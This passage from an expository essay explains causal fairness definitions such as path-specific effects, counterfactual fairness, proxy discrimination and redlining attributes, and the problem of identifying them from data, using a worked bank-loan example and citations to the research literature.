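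- Address and income are lotteries that everyone would enter afresh. Her chances would then be the same as any white applicant's, and she would have a 71 percent chance of approval.

The bank violates counterfactual fairness in both cases, but the size of the violation differs by 14 points. All the group-level effects are the same, so records of how the bank treats other applicants would not help to choose between the two assumptions. An individual-level definition addresses the question a rejected applicant is likely to ask, but it relies on stronger assumptions.

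Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, also define fairness for the individual, but they exempt the paths that someone has judged fair. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along only the unfair paths. If the income path is fair, the applicant keeps her low income, while the bank treats her as white and her address changes as before. Assuming fixed ranks, her chance of approval would be 0.15 + 0.40 × 5/7, or about 44 percent. This definition counts 34 of the 47 percentage points between her and her white counterpart as unfair, and the other 13 come from income.

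### Changing race or changing the proxy

All the path-specific definitions require us to imagine a change of race. Kilbertus and colleagues object that such a change is notoriously hard to conceptualise, especially for an individual, and that no randomised trial could carry it out. They suggest changing the proxy instead. A decision rule exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if, for any two values *p* and *q* of the proxy,

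P(decision | do(proxy = *p*)) = P(decision | do(proxy = *q*))

For the bank, this means comparing approvals when every applicant has a flagged zip code with approvals when every applicant has an unflagged one. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, the bank would approve 32.5 percent in the first case and 67.5 percent in the second. This 35-point difference is much larger than the 15-point path-specific effect through zip code because the path-specific effect also depends on how strongly race influences address. If 50 percent of Black applicants and 51 percent of white applicants lived in unflagged zip codes, the path-specific effect would shrink to 0.3 points, but changing everyone's zip code would still change the approval rate by 35 points. Proxy discrimination measures how much the bank's decisions depend on address, even if address is only weakly related to race.

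The definition works best for proxies, such as names, that are closely tied to the protected attribute and have little other use. Nabi and Shpitser point to experiments in which researchers sent out identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. The name stands in for race on the direct path, so changing it comes close to measuring direct discrimination without anyone having to imagine a change of race.

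A bank cannot always avoid proxy discrimination by ignoring the proxy. If it deletes zip code from its inputs but still uses the value of the applicant's home, which depends on the zip code, then the zip code still affects the decision. To remove that influence, the bank has to subtract the part of the home value that comes from the location, and it needs the zip code to do so. Kilbertus and colleagues call a path through a proxy only *potential* discrimination because explicit use of the proxy can cancel its influence through other features. If the zip code affects none of the bank's other inputs, deleting it is enough.

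### Common causes and spurious effects

The raw gap in approval rates equals the total effect of race only under Zhang and colleagues' assumption that no arrow points into race. If something that causes race also affects the decision by another route, the raw gap includes the influence of that common cause. The path race ← common cause → loan is spurious because it links race to the loan without carrying any effect of race.

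The assumption is clearly wrong for some protected attributes. Certain US states prohibit discrimination on the basis of past convictions, and men have more convictions than women. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a group of applicants, half of them men, in which 99 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a conviction. The employer prefers men, and it also prefers people without convictions:

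| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 6% | 20% |
| Women hired | 1% | 5% |
| Raw hiring rate | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Rate if everyone had this status | 3.5% | 12.5% |

A conviction reduces the chance of being hired by 9 points. The raw rates show almost no difference because nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, whom the employer favours. Nabi and Shpitser find the effect by averaging the rates for men and women in equal proportions. Chiappa and Gillam also adjust for common causes, so neither definition counts the spurious part of a gap as discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues also exclude it, because they consider only paths that follow the arrows from the protected attribute.

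Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, think a gap produced by a common cause of the protected attribute and the decision needs its own measure. (This is Junzhe Zhang, not the Lu Zhang of the redlining definition.) They describe a company that hires only people with a good education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Everyone the company hires is a non-believer, and a rejected believer sues. An expert witness finds that the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring are all zero, because the entire gap comes from the path religion ← education → hiring.

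Zhang and Bareinboim's spurious effect compares two groups as if both had the same value of the protected attribute. For the bank, it is the difference between the approval rate Black applicants would have if they were white and the rate white applicants actually have. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the raw gap always equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect, with the direct effect measured for the reverse change.

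For race, an obvious common cause is the race of a person's parents. Suppose that applicants still live where their parents did, so that address depends on the parents' race and not on the applicant's own:

- parents' race → race;
- parents' race → zip code → loan;
- race → income → loan;
- race → loan.

The bank's rule and records are the same as before, but if a Black applicant became white while her parents did not, she would keep her address. The direct path would raise the approval rate of Black applicants from 35 to 43 percent, and the path through income would then raise it to 51 percent. The remaining 20 points, up to the white rate of 71 percent, are spurious. With equally many Black and white applicants, the total effect of race is now 18.5 points, about half the raw gap.

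So the bank's use of zip codes is indirect discrimination in the first graph and a spurious association in the second. Zhang and colleagues treat zip code as a mediator, as in the first graph, while Plečko and Bareinboim list it as an example of a confounder, a variable associated with the protected attribute but not affected by it. An analyst who uses the second graph and ignores spurious effects would find no discrimination in the textbook case of redlining.

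As defined, counterfactual fairness would let the bank use any cause of race, including the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the list of protected attributes, which they say should normally include the causes of each attribute on it. If the parents' race changes along with the applicant's, her address changes too, and the total effect is 36 points again. This solution works well for race but not for the religious applicants, because education is a cause of belief in that example, and protecting it would stop the company from considering education in hiring at all.

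Zhang and Bareinboim's approach allows both answers, since a spurious effect may or may not be justified. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), the user decides separately whether business necessity covers the direct, the indirect and the spurious effect, and any effect it does not cover must be zero. However, this three-way split does not separate the mediators. In the original loan graph, it combines zip code and income into one indirect effect of 28 points, so an analyst who wants to excuse income but not zip code needs path-specific effects.

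Common causes also determine how far counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires a lender to approve equal shares of each group. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two are basically equivalent, which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes. In the original loan graph, a counterfactually fair bank would have equal approval rates, because Black applicants would be approved at the same rate as if they were white, and that rate would equal the rate for actual white applicants. The second equality fails when race and the decision have a common cause. Even in the original graph, equal approval rates don't imply counterfactual fairness, because the effects of race along different paths can cancel. Here Rosenblatt makes only the weaker claim that a trivial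 modification can make any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair.

The table applies the definitions to a bank that uses race, zip code and income, assuming that income is justified and zip code is not. "Yes" means the influence counts as discrimination.

| Definition | Level | Imagined change | Race itself | Zip code | Income | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Group | Race | Yes, direct | Yes, indirect | No | Assumed absent |
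| Kilbertus and colleagues, unresolved discrimination | Group | Race | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, proxy discrimination | Group | Zip code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Group | Race, on disallowed paths | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kusner and colleagues | Individual | Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if itself protected |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Individual | Race, on unfair paths | Yes | Yes | No | No |
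| Zhang and Bareinboim | Group | Race | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
| Bohren and colleagues | Group | Perceived race, then other characteristics | Yes, direct | Yes, systemic | Depends on the chosen qualification | Included if it separates equally qualified people |

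## What makes an attribute a redlining attribute

Someone must decide that a bank may use income but not zip code before a definition can treat the two differently. The method of Zhang and colleagues does not test whether the use of an attribute can be justified. Their algorithm for removing discrimination takes a list of redlining attributes written by the user, along with the historical records, the protected attribute, the decision and the threshold τ.

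In the loan model, the amount of indirect discrimination found depends on which attributes the user lists as redlining attributes, even though the bank, its records and the causal graph stay the same. Listing only zip code gives 15 percentage points, listing only income gives 8, listing both gives 23, and listing neither gives zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets, with sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the only redlining attribute. They do not explain why they chose marital status. In the Adult dataset, which covers 65,123 people, they found 2.5 points of direct and 17.5 points of indirect discrimination against women in income. Without a redlining attribute, these data would have shown no discrimination against women above the paper's 5-point threshold. In the 2001 Dutch census, the effect of sex on occupation was 22 points direct and 0.1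 points indirect. Employers have no obvious reason to pay people more for being married, but the Adult data record incomes, not employers' decisions, and marriage may be associated with differences in working hours or career breaks that affect pay.

An attribute can be a redlining attribute even if it predicts something the decision-maker may legitimately care about, such as repayment. Race and sex also help to predict many such outcomes, as Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, but the law restricts their use anyway. If predictive value does not justify using race, it does not automatically justify using zip code either. A test based on predictive value would also excuse almost any attribute, because a firm could claim a business necessity for practically any feature that makes its model more accurate, as Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) note in *Marrying Fairness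 and Explainability in Supervised Learning*.

US courts have no formula for deciding which attributes are proxies for race. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, they have called ancestry and geographic location proxies, but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles heavily associated with race. The article argues that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, and that calling it one is a political judgement now often made by programmers.

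### Variables that nobody has labelled

Kilbertus and colleagues also leave the labelling to the user, and nobody will label every input of a model that has hundreds of them. Take again the bank that looks at shopping records, and suppose the user has labelled income as resolving and zip code as a proxy but has not labelled shopping. Race could affect shopping in several ways:

| Path | Sceptical presumption | Benevolent presumption |
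|---|---|---|
| race → shopping → loan | Discrimination | Allowed |
| race → zip code → shopping → loan | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| race → income → shopping → loan | Allowed | Allowed |

The two presumptions disagree only about the path with no labelled variable. On the other paths, shopping takes the status of the variable before it. The verdict therefore depends on how detailed the graph is. If the analyst leaves out income, the path through income becomes a direct arrow from race to shopping, and the sceptic will object to it.

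If the user labels no attributes, the sceptic forbids every path from race to the decision, while the benevolent observer allows every path, including the direct one. Kilbertus and colleagues describe forbidding every path as a causal version of demographic parity. They also think that ruling out all but a few designated features can be too restrictive, because race affects so many things.

Health insurance in the United States already works roughly as the sceptic would like. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers may vary premiums by only four factors: whether the plan covers an individual or a family, geographic area, age and smoking. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, suggest extending this approach, so that firms could distinguish between people only on approved grounds. Geographic area is on the approved list, though,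 so a sceptical presumption still allows the use of addresses if someone approves it.

Their main argument against banning a list of proxies is that a learning algorithm will find others. An insurer's model without access to genetic test results or family history can still infer genetic risk from television habits, spending and location. Each ban leaves the model with less obvious proxies that nobody has thought to label.

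### Proxies and redlining attributes

A proxy is a feature that can stand in for race, whereas a redlining attribute is a mediator whose use we judge unjustified. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, collected the ways in which researchers and lawyers use the word "proxy" and broke them down into relationships that an auditor could test. The main ones are:

- *capacity*: the feature predicts the protected attribute;
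- *use*: the feature affects the model's decisions;
- *impact*: the decisions differ between groups;
- *capacity-induced use*: the model uses the feature because it predicts the protected attribute.

The capacity to predict a protected attribute is common and often harmless. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) mentions photographs of faces, from which an algorithm could easily predict skin colour. A model trained on such photographs for another purpose need not use that information. Capacity also depends on where one measures it. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race in the world as a whole, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company sells its hiring software worldwide but most of the users are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation should count.

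Almost any feature has some capacity to act as a proxy for a protected attribute, so an auditor who searches for proxies will find many. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could, over time, cap how much proxy power a variable may have.

However, a cap would not reproduce the distinction between zip code and income. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, someone guessing race in the loan model would be right 75 percent of the time from zip code and 60 percent of the time from income. The bank uses both features, and both widen the gap in approvals, so income also has capacity, use and impact. We excuse income because a bank needs to know whether applicants can repay, not because its connections to race are weaker than zip code's.

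### How a model moves weight from race to zip code

Capacity-induced use can arise without anyone intending it. Grabowicz and colleagues show this with a linear model of interest rates. Some loan clerks charge

*y* = *b* − *x*₁ − *z*

where *b* is a base rate, *x*₁ is the applicant's relative salary and *z* is race, coded as positive for white applicants and negative for others. White applicants therefore pay less than others with the same salary. Neighbourhood, *x*₂, is positive for wealthy areas and negative for poor ones, but the clerks ignore it.

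A lender trains a model on the clerks' decisions. With all three variables available, least-squares regression recovers the clerks' rule and gives neighbourhood no weight. If the lender withholds race, the model becomes

*ŷ* = *b* − *x*₁ − *r x*₂

where *r* is the correlation between race and neighbourhood. To see where *r* comes from, put every variable on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that salary is unrelated to the other two. Race then consists of a part that neighbourhood predicts, which is *r x*₂, and a remainder that neighbourhood says nothing about. The model can't reproduce the remainder, but the predicted part reduces its errors, so it keeps that. Nobody has told it anything about race.

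A fraction *r*² of the clerks' average racial gap remains. If half the applicants are white, *z* is 1 for them and −1 for the others, so the clerks charge non-white applicants 2 points more on average. White applicants have an average neighbourhood score of *r* and the others −*r*, which makes the new gap 2*r*². A correlation of 0.5 therefore preserves a quarter of the original gap, and a correlation of 0.9 preserves 81 percent. White applicants in poor areas now pay more than the clerks charged them, and non-white applicants in wealthy areas pay less.

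With more features, the share of the gap that remains is the share of the variation in race that the features explain together. Twenty features that each explain little of that variation could together restore most of the gap.

An auditor can use the same calculation as a test by training the model with and without race and comparing the weights on neighbourhood. Here the weight falls from *r* to zero when race is included, so all of it came from race. Tschantz traces this method to a US Federal Trade Commission report on credit scores in car insurance and describes a weakness of the method. Ridge regression, a common technique that penalises large weights, divides the weight equally between two features that carry the same information, so each gets a weight of 1 alone and 0.5 when both are present. The auditor would find that whichever feature he kept was a proxy for the one he withheld,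 and would need outside knowledge to decide which was the proxy.

### Predicting only because of race

Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful to the firm because of its link with that group. In their example, a life insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that greatly increase the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have relatives with these cancers. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genes.

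Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well if the insurer took race into account. Prince and Schwarcz call the racial disparity "merely fortuitous" and would treat it as an ordinary disparate impact.

The test requires data on the protected attribute. Suppose two towns each have equal numbers of Black and white borrowers, with the same zip codes as in the loan model, so that 70 percent of Black and 20 percent of white borrowers have flagged addresses. In Ashby, 20 percent of Black borrowers and 10 percent of white borrowers default, wherever they live. In Milton, 17.8 percent of borrowers in flagged zip codes and 12.7 percent of the others default, whatever their race. A lender that doesn't record race sees default rates of 17.8 and 12.7 percent in both towns and learns the same model. Once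 race is in the data, zip code no longer helps predict default in Ashby but helps as much as before in Milton, so only the Ashby lender is using zip code as a proxy for race.

If race predicts default in Ashby only because Black families there have less wealth, a lender could record wealth, and then neither race nor zip code would improve its predictions. Prince and Schwarcz call this *indirect* proxy discrimination and expect it to decline as firms collect more data. They are more worried about cases where the protected attribute itself causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does, or where it stands in for something hard to measure, such as how carefully young men and women drive. In those cases, a model without the protected attribute will use substitutes for it, and more data will provide better ones.

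Real lending probably lies between the two towns. Hellman argues that zip code would not count as a proxy under the test because it is also correlated with wealth and income, which predict repayment within each racial group. She thinks this makes the test too narrow, since zip code is a standard example of a proxy when a bank's algorithm uses it to exclude Black and Latino borrowers. She takes Prince and Schwarcz to require that *all* of a feature's predictive power come from its link with race. Their own wording is "at least in part", which would cover zip code if even some of its predictive power came from that link. But that version is too broad. If race still predicts default after the lender has taken income into account, income will usually pick up some of race's predictive power and so count as a proxy too.

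### Hard cases

An insurer that sets flood premiums by zip code uses the same feature as the bank. If Black families tend to live on lower ground, race affects the premium through zip code, as it does the bank's decision. But low ground floods whoever lives there, so zip code would predict flooding just as well after accounting for race, and most people would not call it a redlining attribute here. Whether a variable is a redlining attribute therefore depends on the decision. It may also depend on what other data the insurer could use, since zip code would be harder to justify if the insurer had the elevation of each house.

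Hellman once proposed, and later criticised, a different account of proxies, in which a feature is a proxy for race if a history of discrimination or injustice explains their correlation. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds a similar view. This account covers the bank's zip codes, which the narrow reading of Prince and Schwarcz's test misses. It probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk would seek each other's company even if nobody had discriminated against them. The account would also make zip code a proxy in flood insurance if segregation put Black families on low ground. For Hellman, calling a feature a proxy means that we should treat its use like the use of race itself, which seems too severe for an insurer measuring flood risk.

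**School attended.** Hellman also discusses Wellesley College, a women's college in Massachusetts. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and 1 percent of those women went to a women's college. Guessing every applicant's sex from this feature would be right only 50.5 percent of the time, so its capacity averaged over all applicants would be very low. Yet it reveals the sex of each applicant it applies to. An algorithm uses the college as a proxy for sex if it marks these applicants down because past managers underrated women, but not if it marks them up because the college taught them well.

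A first name has almost no bearing on how well someone works, so any predictive power it has must come from something it signals. In their model of health outcomes, Mhasawade and Chunara (*Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, 2021) treat a person's name as a proxy for perceived race and contrast it with a biological factor, which is not a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer with a legitimate reason to hire tall people. Applicants don't put their height on their résumés, so the employer refuses to interview anyone with a traditionally female name, using the name as a proxy for sex and sex as a proxy for height. The employer could instead measure height, which would still exclude more women than men but would no longer be proxy discrimination. Whether height is itself a redlining attribute depends on whether the job really requires it.

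The genetic variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a test for it can help predict race. Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when doctors use it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Prince and Schwarcz's criterion supports him, because the test predicts the disease equally well when the doctor knows the patient's race. If anything, a doctor who went by race would be using race as a proxy for the gene. If an employer refused office jobs to everyone with the variant, the test would still not be a proxy for race, but it would clearly be a redlining attribute.

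Features can predict a protected attribute better together than separately. Tschantz gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which predicts whether she is an immigrant much better once we know which country she lives in. In the extreme case, neither of two features predicts race alone, but together they determine it. Suppose each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and people of one race always give the same answer to both questions while people of the other race always give different answers. If half of each group says yes to each question, neither answer alone predicts race, so an auditor who checks the inputs one at a time will clear both. Whether the model can exploit the pair depends on its type, since a model that only adds up its inputs can't check whether two answers match.

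A list of redlining attributes can include such a combination only if someone adds it to the graph as a variable. Software can help find these combinations. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* (2018) presents an efficient method for detecting proxy use in linear regression models, but the user can exempt a variable whose use is justified, and the search then ignores proxies based on it.

Kilbertus and colleagues require that the protected attribute cause the proxy. Tschantz objects with the case of an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both low costs and willingness to gather carts, so willingness is an effective proxy for low costs even though neither causes the other. One could reply that the employer is really selecting for health. If health is the protected attribute,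 it causes the proxy, and the example meets the requirement.

That reply does not work for an example from Weerts and colleagues, in which education enlarges people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. A hiring algorithm that scores the vocabulary in application letters will put religious applicants at a disadvantage. Religion affects neither vocabulary nor qualifications, so vocabulary can't be a proxy under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition or a redlining attribute under Zhang and colleagues'. Prince and Schwarcz also exclude it, because vocabulary predicts qualifications through education. In both the carts and vocabulary examples, a common cause links the feature to the characteristic of interest, but the employer wants to know about healthcare costs, whereas religion is of no use in the hiring decision.

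### Does race cause zip code?

Boyarskaya, in *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?*, observes that any rigorous discussion of proxies has to uncover the causal relations people assume between the feature, the protected attribute and the outcome. A causal arrow from race to zip code fits a Black family whom landlords and estate agents turn away from white districts, but not a child who lives where her parents already did. Only a mediator can be a redlining attribute, so zip code can be one only in the family's case.

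An arrow from neighbourhood to race is hard to interpret if race is a fixed trait. Mhasawade and Chunara suggest replacing race with the racial discrimination a person experiences, which can depend on where she lives. They treat the neighbourhood's socioeconomic status as a group-level sensitive attribute that influences the individual's sensitive attribute. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person received advantaged treatment at both levels. They cite evidence that, among patients who had been hospitalised with sepsis, those from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to be readmitted even when all their individual risk factors were the same, a difference that adjusting for race alone would not capture.

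In the loan model, race and zip code interact, so an unflagged address adds 40 percentage points to a white applicant's chance of approval and 30 to a Black applicant's. A low-income white applicant has a 15 percent chance in a flagged zip code and a 55 percent chance in an unflagged one. The definitions based on paths from race do not count this difference as discrimination against him. If neighbourhood is a sensitive attribute and we judge its effect on the decision unfair, the difference is unfair to him too. The bank's critics would also no longer have to prove that race causes zip code. Instead, they would have to persuade people to accept neighbourhood as a new protected attribute, which is probably more controversial than protecting race.

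Race and address may also be too closely connected for a causal arrow in either direction. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that officials historically used features such as ancestry, religion, birthplace and residence to decide a person's race, so many "proxies" helped create the categories they now predict. Hellman likewise allows that a feature might be part of a protected attribute, in which case acting on the feature would be acting on the attribute.

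Neighbourhoods raise a further problem because they both affect incomes and depend on them. Mhasawade and Chunara give the example of a person's income, which raises the average income of her neighbourhood, which in turn affects the resources for education there. Their method cannot handle a graph in which an individual characteristic influences the group-level sensitive attribute in this way. An analyst can avoid loops by giving each variable a date, so that an applicant's childhood address affects her adult income and her income affects her present address. But the graph then contains the path

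race → childhood address → income → loan

Someone who considers income a resolving variable will still excuse this path, but a person who objects to any influence of segregated neighbourhoods may label the childhood address a redlining attribute, even though the bank never sees it. Part of the 8-point income effect would then count as indirect discrimination, although Zhang and colleagues regard that effect as explainable in the original graph.

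## When the effect along a path cannot be computed

A path-specific effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the observed data together determine its size. To show that an effect is not identifiable, Avin and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same observed data in which the effect differs. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both models would fit even a million loan applications equally well.

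In the original loan graph, the zip-code effect is identifiable, because the analyst can assemble the approval rate it requires from separate parts of the records:

Σ P(zip | white) × P(income | Black) × P(loan | Black, zip, income)

This formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, list three standard ones:

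- *Consistency*: the address and decision on record for a Black applicant are the ones she would have if an intervention set her race to Black.
- *Sequential ignorability*: among people with the same recorded background, nothing unrecorded affects both race and the later variables, or both a mediator and the decision.
- *Overlap*: the records contain the kinds of people the formula refers to. If no Black applicant lived in an unflagged zip code, they would not show how the bank treats one who does.

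An analyst can use the records to check overlap, but not the other two. The formula also assumes that the address an applicant would have had if she were white is unrelated to the income she has as a Black person. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists this kind of independence between counterfactual worlds as an assumption of its own. No experiment can test it, because no one can be observed in both worlds.

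### The recanting witness

Redlining is harder to measure if income affects where people live. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the path race → income → zip code → loan then counts as redlining, but race → income → loan does not. We therefore have to use the income a Black applicant would have had if she were white to work out her zip code, but her actual income to work out the bank's decision.

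Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, meaning that a chosen path from race passes through it to the decision, while another route from it to the decision is not part of any chosen path. If the analyst has measured every variable that matters, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* restates the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the protected attribute may carry only one value of that attribute. The arrow from race to income would break this rule here because it would have to carry two values.

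Suppose a bank ignores race and approves everyone who has both a high income and an unflagged zip code. Its records look like this:

| | High income | Unflagged zip code, among high earners | Unflagged zip code, among low earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| White applicants | 60% | 90% | 65% |

The bank approves 18 percent of Black applicants (0.4 × 0.45) and 54 percent of white applicants (0.6 × 0.9). If Black applicants had the addresses they would have had as white people, but kept their incomes, only the 40 percent with high incomes could get a loan. Among these, the chance of an unflagged address would be 90 percent for those who would also have earned well as white people and 65 percent for the rest. The records don't show how many belong to each kind:

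| High-earning Black applicants who would also earn well as white people | Approval rate | Redlining effect |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 36% | 18 points |
| 60 percent, as in the white group | 32% | 14 points |
| None of them | 26% | 8 points |

All three rows fit the records equally well. The last is far-fetched because it requires every Black high earner to earn less as a white person. An analyst who assumes that *nobody* would earn less as a white person gets exactly 18 points, but cannot confirm this claim about individuals from the records. Even experiments would not settle it, because Avin and colleagues prove their result for an investigator who knows the outcome of every possible intervention on the variables in the graph.

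The effect can sometimes be computed despite a recanting witness. In the original loan model, an unflagged zip code and a high income each add a fixed amount to a Black applicant's chance of approval, so the approval rate depends only on the share of applicants with each. The redlining effect is still 15 points, regardless of which applicants would have had a high income. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* proves this more generally for linear models of the outcome in which the witness and the later mediator do not interact.

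Whether the effect can be computed also depends on which paths are measured. If a sceptic treats income as a resolving variable, only the path race → zip code → loan remains, and the applicant keeps her actual income throughout. At the bank with two requirements, 90 percent of the high-earning Black applicants would have unflagged addresses, so the effect is 18 points. Calculating it requires no assumption about what they would have earned.

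### Which way the arrow points

Suppose that zip code affects income, perhaps because some districts are closer to good jobs, and that income does not affect zip code. This graph has no recanting witness, because every route from zip code to the loan counts as redlining. Zip code takes the value it would have had for a white applicant, and income changes with the new zip code but not otherwise with race.

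In the records above, 60 percent of Black applicants in unflagged zip codes have high incomes (0.18 out of 0.30). If 80 percent of Black applicants lived in those zip codes, the bank would approve 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of them instead of 18 percent, so the redlining effect is 30 points. The part of income's effect that comes from living in an unflagged zip code now counts as redlining, while the rest is still excused.

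So the same records give 30 points if the arrow points one way and between 8 and 18 if it points the other way. Algorithms that learn graphs from data often cannot determine the direction. They typically test whether variables become independent once others are held fixed, and neither graph implies any such independence among race, zip code and income, because all three are directly connected.

Knowing the order of events can help. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, a later and longer version of their work, Zhang, Wu and Wu specified an order for the variables in the Adult data. Sex, age, race and native country came first, education and marital status second, and everything else third. This left the software to determine the direction of any effect between education and marital status. In the graph it produced, marital status affects income partly through education,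 which doesn't fit people who finished studying before they married.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can hide discrimination almost completely. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and a lender who discriminated directly by gender. With the correct graph, changing gender along the forbidden path changed the decision for 43 percent of the test applicants. Leaving out the arrow from gender to the decision reduced that figure to 1.2 percent. Adding an arrow that should not have been there was a much safer error in this simulation, raising the figure only to 44.5 percent.

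### What no amount of data can show

Equal approval rates and equal error rates need no causal graph because they depend only on the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of protected attribute, features, outcome and prediction occurs. Kilbertus and colleagues constructed two graphs that generate the same data, proving that no such criterion can determine in general whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

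The graphs represent two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. The protected attribute A is 1 or −1, X₁ is a resolving variable, X₂ is another feature, and in both scenarios

X₁ = A + X₂

In one scenario, A affects X₁, and X₁ affects the outcome. X₂ is a by-product, calculated as X₁ − A. The best prediction uses X₁ alone, so A affects the prediction only through X₁, the resolving variable. In the other scenario, A affects the outcome, the outcome affects X₂, and X₁ is the by-product. The best prediction then combines A with X₂, so A affects the prediction along paths that avoid the resolving variable. But A + X₂ equals X₁, so the two predictors give identical scores.

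Kilbertus and colleagues choose the remaining probabilities so that both scenarios produce the same data. For example, the chance of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₁)) in both. One can tell from the data that the three numbers satisfy the equation, but not which of them was calculated from the others.

Data can still help despite the theorem. The two scenarios produce the same data only because an exact equation ties the variables together, which violates a condition called faithfulness. Roughly, faithfulness requires that any independence between variables come from missing arrows in the graph, not from a numerical coincidence. Where it holds, the data rule out some graphs and can sometimes settle the question. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors. The loan example also shows that the size of an effect can depend on the graph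 even without an exact equation.

### Hidden common causes

A lender's records leave out much that affects both applicants' finances and the lender's decisions. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) mentions inherited wealth, neighbourhood disinvestment, wage discrimination and school quality. Zhang and colleagues show that the direct effect is always identifiable in their framework, but they assume that there are no hidden common causes. If there is one, an analyst can get even the sign of the direct effect wrong.

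Suppose half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants are reliable workers, and the loan officer learns which ones from references that are not recorded in the database. Because employers discriminate, Black applicants have high incomes only if they are reliable, whereas white applicants have high incomes whether or not they are. The bank lends to every reliable white applicant, to 80 percent of reliable Black applicants and to nobody else. An analyst who compares high earners finds that the bank approves 80 percent of the Black applicants and only 50 percent of the white ones. The bank seems to favour Black applicants by 30 percentage points, although it rejects a fifth of the reliable ones because of their race. The comparison is misleading because all of the Black high earners are reliable, but only half of the white high earners are.

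A hidden common cause of two *mediators* is a separate problem. If inherited wealth affects both zip code and income, then the zip code an applicant would have had as a white person is related to the income she has as a Black person. The formula for the zip-code effect then fails, even if no arrow connects zip code and income. Shpitser's recanting district criterion (2013) covers such cases. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of the recanting witness criterion.

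### People missing from the records

Loan records contain only people who applied. In the original loan model, 700 of every 1,000 Black people who want a loan live in flagged zip codes. If 600 of these expect a refusal and don't apply, the bank receives applications from 100 Black people in flagged zip codes and 300 in unflagged ones. Then 75 percent of Black applicants live in unflagged zip codes, close to the white group's 80 percent. The zip-code effect among applicants is therefore 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points, instead of 15. The bank's rule seems less harmful, though it hasn't changed, because most of the people it would have refused never applied.

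Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, make the same point using the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. They found selection of some kind in 85 percent of the 14 benchmark datasets they examined. A bank that wants to predict repayment has a further problem, because it can observe repayment only for people whose loans it approved. Fawkes and colleagues think there is no general solution, since the right population depends on the model's purpose, but they think analysts should say which population they mean.

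Police records can mislead in the same way if they cover only the people whom officers stopped. Suppose officers stop white people only on strong grounds, but stop Black people on weak grounds as well. If they then arrest the same share of the people stopped in each group, the equal arrest rates may hide discrimination in both the stops and the arrests.

### Bounds

When the data do not determine an effect, they may still limit it to a range. When there is a recanting witness, Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper bound by giving each applicant the most favourable values of the mediators on the problematic paths, and a lower bound by giving her the least favourable. They report indirect discrimination if the lower bound is above the threshold τ, no indirect discrimination if the upper bound is below τ in both directions, and "unknown" otherwise.

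In the Adult data, the indirect effect of sex on having a high income lies between −11.4 and 36.1 percentage points when education is the redlining attribute. With a threshold of 5 points, this range is compatible with severe discrimination against women, no discrimination, or an advantage for women. When type of employer is the redlining attribute, the bounds are −1.4 and 1.6 points, which rules out indirect discrimination above the threshold.

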